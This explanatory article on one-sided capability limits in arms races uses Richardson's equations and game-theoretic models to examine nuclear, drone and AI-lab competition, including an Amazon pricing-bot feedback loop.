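# One-sided capability limits: when restraint by one rival stabilises a competition

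## What a one-sided limit is and what it is meant to stabilise

A one-sided capability limit is a cap that one party in a competition puts on its own systems without requiring its rival to do the same. Capability means what those systems can do in the competition, such as the range of weapons, skill at breaking into computer networks, or the strength of artificial intelligence (AI) models. When both rivals accept a cap, by signing an agreement or matching each other's steps, the limit is mutual. Much of the thinking about such limits comes from Cold War nuclear strategy. It is now relevant to AI too, since some AI companies paused parts of their own work in 2026.

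In a hypothetical case, two rival mid-sized states, A and B, have laboratories that already fly prototype strike drones able to detect and kill without a human confirming the target. A's parliament and public fear both falling behind and unleashing something nobody can control. If A caps its drones, B may cap its own, carry on as before, or speed up. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case like this among 1,535 scenarios that test how AI language models choose when the outcome also depends on someone else's choice.

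The line between one-sided and mutual limits is not always sharp. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) discusses a pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then keeping without a formal agreement. Each would probably have resumed testing if the other had, so the pause was still a mutual limit. A's cap on its drones is one-sided if A adopts it without making B's restraint a condition.

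A cap on capability also differs from a promise about use. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" for a strategy in which the United States might well acquire overwhelming AI systems but would commit not to threaten other countries' survival with them. State A, by contrast, limits its capability by going without some of the drones.

### Level, speed and kind

A can limit its capability in three ways. It can cap the level, for instance by never holding more than 100 drones. It can cap growth, for instance by adding no more than ten drones a year. Or it can give up one dangerous kind of capability and keep the rest. It might hold no drones that can destroy B's aircraft on the ground, but as many as it likes for intercepting intruders over its own territory.

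The difference between level and speed matters most when one side is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country that both develop advanced AI. If the leader pauses, its level stays fixed and the follower catches up. If the leader only slows down, it can stay ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. Even then, the slowdown shortens the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader later halted completely.

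Nuclear policy offers a clear case of a cap on one kind of capability. In 2010 the Obama administration backed "deMIRVing" American land-based missiles, which means putting one warhead on each missile instead of several and need not change the number of missiles. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) recounts that the stated reason was to reduce the incentive for either side to strike first. A missile with several warheads can destroy several targets, but it is also a tempting target because one incoming warhead can destroy all its warheads. In a 2017 talk to physicists, the nonproliferation analyst Joshua Pollack similarly suggested that a state might voluntarily forgo whole classes of new weapons that it judges too destabilising, such as long-range conventional missiles precise enough to hit an enemy's strategic forces.

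Caps of this kind require more knowledge than a cap on numbers. Schelling argued that whether a measure promotes military stability is very unlikely to correspond to whether it involves more weapons or fewer. Missile submarines on both sides are welcome if they are good at surviving an attack and retaliating, but unwelcome if they are good at creeping close to strike without warning. The judgement can also go out of date, since a satellite that both sides welcomed for the warning it provided may turn out a year later to be good at finding targets.

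### Race stability, crisis stability and equilibrium

A and B can end up in trouble even if neither wants to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Germany's overseas trade was vulnerable to that navy whether Britain intended it or not. Similarly, drones that A buys to protect its border can fly across it, so B has to plan for what they can do.

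Two things can then go wrong, the first being that the build-up never ends. Race stability means that it settles at finite levels instead. Suppose A adds 100 drones, B answers with 50, A answers those with 25, and so on. The additions shrink towards zero and the build-up stops. If each side instead answers every 100 new drones with 120, the additions grow without end. The ratio of each addition to the one it answers is called the reaction coefficient, and it is central to the Richardson equations, a classic mathematical model of arms races. Jervis tied this ratio to technology, arguing that when defending is cheaper than attacking, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival did, so the build-up stops.

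The other danger is that one side attacks first. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when it expects war. Without it, fear alone can start a war that neither side wants. Pollack quotes the reasoning Schelling made famous, in which each side guesses what the other is thinking and concludes, "so he thinks we will; so he will; so we must."

These definitions are narrow. Officials often use "strategic stability" far more loosely, sometimes to mean peaceful relations in general, but Acton prefers the narrow usage. He also sees the two kinds of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales, because a state that fears a first strike may launch its weapons within minutes or spend years building more of them. It still helps to distinguish them when judging a cap, because the same cap can improve one and damage the other.

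A one-sided cap can end a race in numbers and still make a first strike more attractive. Suppose A and B each have 100 drones parked at known airfields, and an attacking drone has an even chance of destroying the parked drone it targets. If B strikes first with its whole fleet, about 50 of A's drones survive to hit back. Now suppose A caps its fleet at 30 while B stays at 100. The race in numbers may well be over, since B no longer has a large fleet to keep up with. But B can now send three drones against each of A's. On average fewer than four of the 30 survive (30 × 1/8 = 3.75), and B still has ten in reserve. B can now destroy nearly all of A's fleet by striking first, which it could not do before, and A, knowing this, has a reason to launch at the first alarm.

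A cap on the kinds of attack a side can make, rather than on its number of weapons, can have the reverse effect, reducing the danger of a sudden war while speeding up the arms race. If A keeps 100 drones but gives up the ability to hit aircraft on the ground, B need not fear losing its fleet in a surprise attack, and so has one less reason to strike early. But B may still worry that its own drones can't get past A's interceptors. It may then build more drones, and A may build more interceptors in response.

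These calculations cover only hardware. Acton notes that Cold War analysts put tremendous effort into modelling nuclear exchanges this way but left out what they could not easily quantify, such as emotion, bad advice and misperception. He considers a force that can survive a first strike necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient. Formal work still supports the point that fewer weapons need not mean less danger. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) modelled a missile war between two nuclear states and found that an arms race could lead to peace and a disarming race to war, depending on how many missiles each side started and finished with.

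Equilibrium is different from either kind of stability. It is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be safe or good for anyone.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the case against restraint alone

The most familiar example of a bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two parties choose at the same time between cooperating and exploiting each other. Cobben and colleagues wrote their drone scenario to fit this game. Each state can limit its drones or accelerate. The table shows how each side ranks the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

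| | B limits | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A accelerates** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If A and B both limit their capabilities, they keep rough parity and run less risk of accidental escalation. Both are worse off if both accelerate, because they pay for an arms race and constantly risk a misfire. If only A limits, B's swarms outmatch A's piloted aircraft and B dominates the region, which is the worst outcome for A and the best for B.

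If B limits, A gets 4 by accelerating and 3 by limiting. If B accelerates, A gets 2 by accelerating and 1 by limiting. A's best reply, the choice that serves it best given what B does, is therefore always to accelerate, and the same holds for B. Mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium in the table, and it leaves each with 2, although both would have preferred the outcome in which each gets 3.

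This leads to the standard objection to one-sided limits, that restraint by one side alone is surrender. If only A holds back in the arms race, its payoff drops from 2 to 1 and B's rises from 2 to 4. B has no reason to follow, since that would lower its payoff to 3. A has made itself weaker, rewarded B for racing, and given away the one thing it could have traded for a limit on B's side. Jervis argued that each party would give up the power to exploit others if the others were similarly restrained, but that otherwise it is in its interest to keep that power. He also thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that is easier to destroy is less able to wait and see what its rivals do.

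Governments reasoned like this before game theory had a name for it. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson weighed up building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. Nicholson concluded that the balance of advantage lay with building. (He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which, as Jervis remarks, strongly biased the analysis.)

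The objection is stronger if B is ambitious as well as frightened. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, compares two explanations of war. In the spiral model, states that fear each other arm, alarm each other further and stumble into conflict, as many people think they did in 1914. In deterrence theory, war comes because a state failed to build the strength and make the threats that would have dissuaded an aggressor. His example is Britain's conciliation of Germany before 1939. An aggressor sees a neighbour's cap on its forces as an opportunity. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, goes further, arguing that if a state's surroundings do require a build-up, arming is its best policy, even counting the war that the build-up might provoke.

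In AI, the stakes of falling behind may be even larger. Patell and Guest note that a small lead in AI may compound into a much larger one, giving the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They doubt that such an advantage is clearly attainable. But if it is, a country that caps its own capabilities and misjudges its rival may be unable to recover. Gan concludes that one-sided restraint leaves a country exposed, whereas restraint by both countries benefits each of them.

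Many people who want a slowdown accept the objection to one-sided limits. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They sought a mutual limit because they believed that no single laboratory could ease off alone, given "intense competitive pressure".

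### How a one-sided limit might still work

There are three routes by which A's cap could nonetheless leave A better off. Each depends on something that the table leaves out.

A's cap may lead B to build less. The table treats B's preferences as fixed, but B may want drones mainly because A has them. In that case, B will want fewer when A has fewer, and the build-up can settle at a lower level without any agreement. The cap will not have this effect if B builds for reasons of its own, such as to dominate the region or to keep its factories busy.

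The cap may remove the rival's fear of attack. Suppose B expects A's swarms to be able to disarm it next year. Then B has a reason to attack this year, so A's expected superiority puts A in danger. Patell and Guest warn that AI could create the same danger. A government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might turn to preventive war, even if the advantage was never technically possible. They look for promises about use that could calm this fear, and they mention but do not study the option of not building the feared capability. Jervis, too, saw value in giving up some ability to harm the other side, because an opponent who feels less vulnerable can cooperate at less risk. He added that the opponent may instead use its new safety to commit hostile acts.

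Finally, the cap may give A time for safety work. This doesn't depend on B responding, but A must be ahead and have a good use for the delay, such as making sure that its drones don't fire on the wrong target. In Gan's model, a country that pauses its AI development can continue its safety research, and what it learns makes every stronger system it builds later less dangerous. The follower eventually catches up, but more slowly than its distance behind would suggest, because part of its progress comes from borrowing from the leader, and there is less to borrow as the gap closes. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to draw level with a leader that has stopped, though he presents these figures as an illustration, not as estimates for any real country.

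Researchers can use theory to establish which conditions make a one-sided limit stabilising if the rivals behave as modelled. They can use simulation to estimate the size and timing of the effect within one specified scenario. Experiments show how people or AI models choose when the payoffs are known and the stakes are small. Historical cases show what real rivals did under real danger, but not what they would have done if nobody had held back.

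## Theory: how much restraint an arms race needs from one side or from both

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, tried to describe the causes of that war in equations. His arms race model consists of two of them, one for each side. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their role in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics. If x is state A's capability and y is state B's, the equations are:

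x′ = ky − αx + g

y′ = lx − βy + h

Here x′ is the speed at which A's capability changes, for example in drones per year, and y′ is the same for B. The term ky is A's reaction to B. If k = 2, every drone B has pushes A to add two a year. The term −αx is the drag of A's own arsenal, which Richardson put down to fatigue and expense. The more drones A has, the more they cost to maintain and the stronger the pressure to cut back. The constant g is A's grievance, a push to arm that would remain even if B had no drones. It is negative when A is content. The corresponding constants for B are l for reaction, β for drag and h for grievance.

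### The condition for a race to settle

Suppose A acquires one extra drone and keeps it. B's fleet grows until the drag of its own size balances the extra fear, which happens once B has added l/β drones. A eventually answers each of those with k/α of its own. After one full round, the original drone has led A to add kl/(αβ) more. The rounds shrink, and the race settles, only if that number is below 1, which means that

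αβ > kl

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the formal version. There is one pair of levels at which both fleets would stop changing. Any distance from those resting levels changes over time as a combination of terms of the form e^(λt), where λ solves λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0. This equation always has two real solutions. Their sum is −(α + β), which is negative, and their product is αβ − kl. If the product is positive, both solutions are negative and the distance dies away. If the product is negative, one solution is positive and the distance grows exponentially. The resting levels are

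x = (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl) and y = (lg + αh)/(αβ − kl)

The grievances g and h do not appear in the stability condition, so two states with no quarrel can still end up in a race if they react strongly enough to each other. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. This matters for one-sided limits because A's restraint can calm B's defensiveness but does not change B's grievance, h.

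### Why acting alone costs the square

If k = l = 2 and α, β, g and h are all 1, then kl is 4 and αβ is 1, so the race escalates without limit and each fleet eventually doubles about every eight months. To stabilise the race through equal restraint, A and B must each cut their reaction coefficient to below 1, half its original value. If A acts alone, l stays at 2 and k must fall below 0.5, a quarter of its original value.

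Because the condition multiplies k by l, one side acting alone must divide its reaction by the square of the factor each side would need if both acted. For example, if both sides would each have to divide their reaction by 3, one side alone would have to divide its own by 9.

The rule is sometimes less harsh than it sounds. In a race that is only just out of control, where a 5% cut in each side's reaction would be enough, A alone needs to cut its reaction by a little under 10%. In a race where each side would have to cut its reaction by 90%, A alone has to cut its own by 99%.

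A can also meet the condition by raising α, for example with a law that forces it to retire drones sooner, because A affects the condition only through the ratio k/α. Halving k and doubling α has the same effect on the condition as dividing k by four. Since k can fall to zero, A alone can always stop the race from running away in this model, as long as β is above zero.

Just meeting the condition is not much use, though. The table shows where the two fleets settle for different amounts of restraint.

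| | k | l | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only just restrains itself enough | 0.45 | 2 | 14.5 | 30 |
| A restrains itself further | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A stops reacting altogether | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A and B share the restraint | 0.632 | 0.632 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

When k is 0.45, the fleets also take about 20 years to get most of the way to their resting levels, compared with less than three years when k is 0.2.

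### Who pays

The case in which A settles at 2 and the case in which both sides settle at 2.7 are equally stable, because kl is 0.4 in both. But compared with a mutual limit, restraint by A alone leaves A with less and its rival with nearly twice as much. The two fleets together are also larger, at 7 instead of 5.4. In this example, for any given kl, the total is lowest when the two sides react equally.

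Once A is acting alone, however, further restraint narrows the gap from 15.5 to 3 to 2, because B's fleet shrinks by more than A's. But the ratio rises, with B going from about twice A's strength to three times. Whether A should care about the gap or the ratio depends on the weapons. If B could destroy A's drones on their airfields, as in the earlier example, A should care about the ratio.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. It argues that a country that pauses alone loses security if its opponent continues to race. In Richardson's model, A's pause could also slow B, because B's build-up depends partly on A's. Suppose we apply the security measure to fleets, with a rivalry coefficient of 2. If A holds back at 2 and B builds to 5, A's security is 2 − (2 × 5) = −8. In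 an unrestrained race between equal fleets, A's security is minus the size of either fleet, so A does better by holding back if the race would otherwise take both fleets past 8. With a coefficient of 1, A's security stays at zero however large an equal race gets, and a government that cared only about this measure would never hold back.

With a third rival, a state acting alone has to hold back even more. Smith notes that three countries can form an unstable trio even when every pair would be stable. Suppose each of three states reacts to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.7, and all have a drag of 1. Any two of them alone would settle, since 0.7 × 0.7 is less than 1, but with all three the arms race grows without limit. If all three hold back equally, each needs a coefficient below 0.5, a cut by a factor of 1.4. If only A holds back, its coefficient must fall below about 0.21, a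 cut by a factor of 3.3. If the other two react to each other with coefficients above 1, nothing A does will stop them.

### What a hard cap does

A can also build up to a fixed level and stop there, however much B builds. If A stops at 10, B's equation becomes y′ = 20 − y + 1, and B settles at 21. B levels off whatever k was before, so a hard cap does not have to meet a threshold and the square rule does not apply.

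The race ends, but the gap of 11 may be intolerable, and it makes the cap harder to keep. With A at 10 and B at 21, A's equation still gives an increase of 2 × 21 − 10 + 1 = 33 drones a year. A's government has to resist that pressure every year, and if a new government gives in, the race starts again. A state that has come to react less, with k at 0.2, faces no such pressure at its resting level.

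Lowering A's cap by one drone reduces B's final fleet by l/β = 2. With a cap of 5, B stops at 11. Capping how many drones A adds each year is less effective. If A adds ten a year, B ends up adding twenty a year, so the race stops accelerating but never levels off. A one-time cut is weaker still. Even if A scraps its whole fleet, it will rearm unless B has no arms and A has no grievance.

The figure of 21 also depends on what B is reacting to. Richardson distinguished fear, which responds to the size of the other side's arsenal, from rivalry, which responds to the difference between the two arsenals. If B only wants to close the gap, its equation is y′ = 2(x − y) − y + 1, and when A stops at 10, B stops at 7, below A's cap. A race driven only by this kind of rivalry always settles. Richardson thought this version inadequate on its own because arms races do occur, but he had no doubt that rivalry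 played some part. The gap that critics of one-sided limits worry about is therefore mostly a danger when the rival is frightened.

### Rivals that a cap cannot hold

When A stops at 10, B settles at (10l + h)/β. That formula contains the two ways in which even a hard cap fails.

If B is ambitious for its own reasons, h is large. With h at 100, B settles at 120, and if A gave up all its drones, B would still keep 100. If B feels little cost pressure, β is close to zero. With β at 0.1, B heads for 210, and with β at zero, it adds 21 drones a year forever. No cut in k can then stabilise the race, because αβ is zero and can't exceed kl.

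Analysts can't easily tell from data whether a rival is of this second kind. Smith points out that β might stand for fatigue, bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a country moves towards an arsenal it has already decided on. Suppose B has decided to hold two drones for every one of A's, plus one more. A small β then means only that B takes longer to reach 21, where it still stops. An analyst who estimates a small β therefore doesn't know whether the cap will fail or take a long time to work.

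A limit may protect A even from a rival that never slows down, if A gives up something the rival would have exploited. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model attackers and defenders who both use AI agents (systems that act on their own). In their model, a defender that entirely removes a dangerous power from its own agents is safe from misuse of that power however skilled attackers become, while one that relies on detecting misuse has to keep improving as the attackers do.

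### Two pricing programs on Amazon

A real loop of this form ran on Amazon in April 2011. Eisen describes it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his biology laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies on sale, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91. Both sellers evidently set their prices by program. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

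Neither pricing rule looks dangerous alone, but their factors multiply to 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day until 18 April, when bordeebook was asking $23,698,655.93. Eisen concluded that all it took was two factors whose product was greater than 1, which matches Richardson's condition.

To stop the loop, each seller would have had to cut its multiplier by just over 11% if they shared the change equally, or by just over 21% if only one of them acted. Acting alone, profnath would have had to undercut its rival by a fifth instead of a fraction of a percent, while bordeebook would have had to reduce its mark-up to less than 0.2%. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed its mark-up to cover the cost of buying profnath's copy if an order came in. If so, bordeebook couldn't have stopped the loop alone and stayed in business.

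A hard cap would have been far cheaper. Had profnath simply refused to charge more than $100, bordeebook would have stopped at about $127, and profnath would have lost nothing, since nobody was going to pay millions. (The sellers would have needed a minimum price as well if they had reduced their multipliers, because with a product below 1 both prices slide towards zero.)

On 19 April profnath made a one-time price cut to $106.23, and bordeebook's program soon lowered its price to $134.97. If profnath had then gone back to its old rule, prices would have returned to their peak in about 51 days.

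### When the rivals circle each other

In some contests one side's gain is the other's loss, and the two chase each other round instead of climbing. Suppose A can hide its drones at northern or southern bases and B can search in the north or the south. Let x be how far A leans north and y how far B's search leans north. B follows A, and A moves away from wherever B is looking:

x′ = −cy − ax

y′ = cx − by

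The constant c measures how fast each side responds to the other. The constants a and b measure restraint, which here means moving back towards an even split instead of chasing the latest advantage. Without restraint, the two sides circle forever. A goes north, B follows, then A goes south and B follows again.

The equation for λ is now λ² + (a + b)λ + ab + c² = 0. When restraint is light compared with c, the swings shrink at the rate (a + b)/2, so the two sides' restraint adds instead of multiplying. With c at 1, a pull of 0.1 on each side shrinks the swings as fast as a pull of 0.2 on A's side alone. One side acting alone therefore needs twice the restraint that each side would need if both acted, rather than the square of that amount.

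These equations also have no threshold, because any restraint by either side makes the swings shrink. A threshold appears if the players move in steps, since each step carries them slightly too far and makes the swings grow. With steps of a tenth of a time unit and c at 1, two restrained players need a pull of about 0.05 each to stop the swings from growing, and one alone again needs double that, 0.1. Engineers see similar cycles when they train neural networks against each other.

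However, heavy restraint by one side can be counterproductive. If B has no restraint, the cycle settles fastest when A's pull is 2c. With a stronger pull, A hardly moves, so B gets little signal that it is looking in the wrong place and drifts back slowly. With c at 1, raising A's pull from 2 to 4 cuts the speed of settling by almost three quarters. If both sides are equally restrained, more restraint always settles the cycle faster.

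### Slow reactions

Governments take time to notice a rival's build-up, argue about it and build something in reply. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, delay both the reaction and the drag in Richardson's equations by a fixed time τ. They prove that even when αβ is larger than kl, the race settles only if τ is shorter than

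π/(4D) × [(α + β) − √((α + β)² − 4D)], where D = αβ − kl

An analysis by Hill in 1978 had put this limit three times too high.

In the running example, with k at 0.2 and l at 2, the longest tolerable delay is 0.96 years. It is the same when both coefficients are 0.632, so one-sided and shared restraint tolerate the same delay if the product of the coefficients is the same. But A's restraint can at most double the tolerable delay, from 0.79 years in a race that only just meets the condition to 1.57 years if A stops reacting altogether.

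The delay also means that cutting k and raising α no longer have the same effect. Suppose A lowers its ratio k/α to 0.4. If it cuts k from 2 to 0.4, the race stays stable with a delay of up to 0.83 years. If it leaves k at 2 and raises α to 5, the limit is 0.27 years, or about three months, because a strong correction that acts late overshoots.

Past the limit, fleet sizes begin to rise and fall repeatedly. Faria and Martynyuk find that in a more realistic version with nonlinear hostility, these swings can become a lasting cycle or turn into escalation, depending on how hostility changes as arsenals grow. They conclude that peace is impossible beyond a certain reaction time, even if both sides want it.

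That claim is too strong because it depends on a modelling choice. In the equations, A responds to the cost of its own drones with the same delay as it responds to B's drones. If each side responded to its own costs at once and was late only in reacting to the other, the race would settle however long the delay, as long as αβ exceeded kl. Each round of reactions would arrive later but would still be smaller than the last. A finance ministry usually knows what its own army costs before it knows what the rival has built, so the truth probably lies between the two versions.

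Delay can also weaken a mutual limit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies whose internal systems are ahead of those they have released. The longer that lag, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival can respond, and the more tempting it is to break a shared slowdown. A one-sided limit doesn't have this problem, because the rival has made no promise to break.

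### How far to trust the equations

Richardson tested his model on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He treated trade as a counterweight to arms and assumed that the two alliances reacted equally strongly. The model then implies that total spending grows in proportion to how far it exceeds a threshold. The data from 1909 to 1913 fitted this very well, with a threshold of about £195 million, just below the £199.2 million spent in 1909.

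In the fitted model, only the two alliances' combined spending matters, and below the threshold goodwill outweighs fear and spending falls by itself. Taken literally, the model implies that either alliance could have ended the race alone in 1909 by cutting a little over £4 million, about 5% of the German and Austrian budgets. By 1913 the total was £289 million and the necessary cut was £94 million, more than half of what France and Russia were spending.

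Four data points are too few to rely on that heavily. Smith also explains that the good fit doesn't show that the two countries were reacting to each other, because spending can also grow exponentially when each country's own arms industry and military push for more, or when both countries are responding to a third. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, studied how weapons programmes come about and called the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". If he is right, l is small and h is large, and a cap by A would achieve little.

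According to Smith, most surveys find only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type, and the estimates change with the choice of spending measure and control variables. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 showed some sign of a steady action-reaction process, but that process seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. The square rule is therefore best treated as a result about how reactions combine, and a government can't use it to calculate how many drones to give up.

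The deeper objection to Richardson's model is that its rivals don't make decisions. Richardson himself said his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think", and rivals who do think may behave quite differently. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who invest in AI for cyber operations, each adjusting towards its best reply to the other. Under the paper's assumptions, the contest settles at the same point wherever it starts, although that point can be expensive for both.

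Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, also criticises Richardson models for containing no choices, and builds a model in which states decide in each period whether to arm and whether to attack. In one possible outcome, two equal states build up to the first level at which a sudden burst of arming no longer gives either enough of an advantage to be worthwhile. This suggests that if A caps itself below that level, B may find such a burst worthwhile, even though the reaction coefficients in Richardson's equations imply that the race should settle.

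## Theory: when the rival slows down and when it fills the gap

A government that does stop to think will weigh what more capability would bring against what it would cost. Let x be A's capability and y be B's. Suppose each extra unit is worth r + s·x to B, and the units get harder to build, so that the first costs 1, the second 2 and so on. B builds until the next unit would cost more than it is worth, so its best reply is

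y = r + s·x

The constant r is what B would build if A had nothing, and s is how much more B builds for each unit A has. If s is positive, B builds less when A builds less, and economists call the two sides' choices strategic complements. If s is negative, B builds more when A builds less, and the choices are strategic substitutes. B's resting level in Richardson's model has the same form, with s equal to l/β. But in his model s can't be negative, so his equations leave out rivals that fill the gap.

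When A gives up one unit, B's capability changes by −s, so the total changes by −(1 + s). If s is 0.5, B also gives up half a unit and the total falls by 1.5. If s is −0.5, B adds half a unit and the total falls by only 0.5. If s is below −1, B adds more than A gave up and the total rises.

A rival that builds out of fear has a positive s. A negative s can arise when the two sides compete for a prize, though the sign depends on which side is ahead. In a standard contest model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1, B's best reply to an effort of x by A is 10√x − x. When A puts in 64, B is unlikely to win and puts in only 16. If A cuts its effort to 49, B has a better chance and raises its own to 21, filling a third of the gap. But if A starts at 16 and cuts to 9, B's effort falls from 24 to 21, because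 B is ahead and needs less effort to stay there.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn modelled AI firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off.

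Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic. He models three AI labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. When one lab adopts the share that would be best for all three together, the others slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls by much less than it would if all three had to adopt it. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize is structured and need not reinforce the restraint. If every lab published its findings at once, no lab could get ahead and all three would voluntarily choose the slower pace.

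### What the danger depends on

Whether A's cut makes anyone safer depends on how the two rivals' capabilities create the danger. Suppose A and B both start with a capability of 10 and A cuts to 6. If B's best reply is 5 + 0.5x, where x is A's capability, B falls to 8. If it is 15 − 0.5x, B rises to 12. Suppose also that A has ten teams checking its systems for faults and B has only five.

| What the danger depends on | Before the cut | B builds less | B builds more |
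|---|---|---|---|
| Total capability | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| The most capable system | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| B's lead over A | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| The least careful developer (B's checking teams per unit of capability) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

If the danger depends on the total, A's cut helps in both cases. The danger depends on the total in Gan's model, because a catastrophe can start at any lab and the labs' risks add up.

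If only the most capable system matters, A's cut helps when B follows and does harm when B fills the gap. If B doesn't react, the cut achieves nothing, because B still has a system at 10. If A were ahead, its cut would lower the danger directly until A was level with B.

If A judges the danger by the gap, the cut makes things worse in both cases. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* measures security by a weighted version of this gap. When A gives up one unit of capability, its security changes by s times the rivalry coefficient (the weight on B's capability), minus 1. With s at 0.5, A gains only if the coefficient is above 2. The paper argues against pausing alone on the assumption that the rival keeps racing, which amounts to setting s at zero. The measure has no term for a disaster that would hit both countries.

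When safety depends on the least careful developer, it matters which developer cuts back. In the table that developer is B, so A's restraint helps only if it leads B to build less. If A had five checking teams and B ten, A's cut would raise the lowest figure from 0.50 to 0.83 in both cases, because A would be removing the worst danger, which would be its own.

### When only the leader's systems are dangerous

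In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. Disaster can happen only while at least one of them is still developing, and the risk depends on the progress of the more advanced one. A company whose rival has stopped will carry on as long as the percentage gain in its profits from another month's work exceeds the chance of disaster in that month. If the gain is 3%, for example, it carries on at a risk of 2% but stops at a risk of 4%.

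Fudenberg and Koh assume that this percentage gain is at least as large when the rival is more advanced. B therefore stops no later if A stops early than if A stops late. But B still goes at least as far as a company with no rivals would, which limits what A can achieve alone. If both companies are still developing when the risk outweighs the gain for two equal rivals, either can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and stop at once. If each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops.

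In their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the companies can pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the top development speed, and danger arises only once the most capable system overtakes it. Each company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on a measure of how likely disaster is during a race. If this measure is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, both a race and a slowdown are possible.

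With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the two values are 0.5 and 1. When the measure is above 1, a leader that is level with safety research gains by slowing to a safe pace for a while, even if the follower never slows down. At 0.9, doing so leaves it slightly worse off. In an example where the leader starts with twice the follower's capability, slowing down while the follower keeps racing lowers the value of the leader's future profits by about 1.5%. If the follower is willing to slow down once it has caught up, the leader does better by slowing down first. The follower then closes the gap, but this doesn't add to the danger because it never overtakes the leader.

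### One set of payoffs, three games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, reduces the race to a choice between two speeds. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either proceeds carefully or accelerates by spending less effort on reducing risks. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

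Let F be the value of finishing first, G the value of finishing second, and z the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − z)(F − G) > c

Suppose that F is 100, G is 20 and z is 25%. The left side is then 20. The table shows A's expected payoff for different costs.

| Shared cost | Both careful | Only A careful | Only A accelerates | Both accelerate | Game |
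|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 30 | Stag Hunt |
| 10 if one accelerates, 40 if both do | 60 | 30 | 70 | 20 | Chicken |

With a cost of 10, A does better by accelerating, whatever B does. With a cost of 30, A does best by matching B. This second case is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both countries are careful and a worse one in which both accelerate.

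In the last row, two accelerating countries are more dangerous than one, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues mention but do not model. This can produce Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A's best reply is now to do the opposite of B. If B accelerates, A gets 30 by being careful and only 20 by accelerating. But B gets 70 when A is careful, so it has no reason to be careful too. Both countries would like to be the one that accelerates, so the one known to be more afraid of a catastrophe may well end up holding back.

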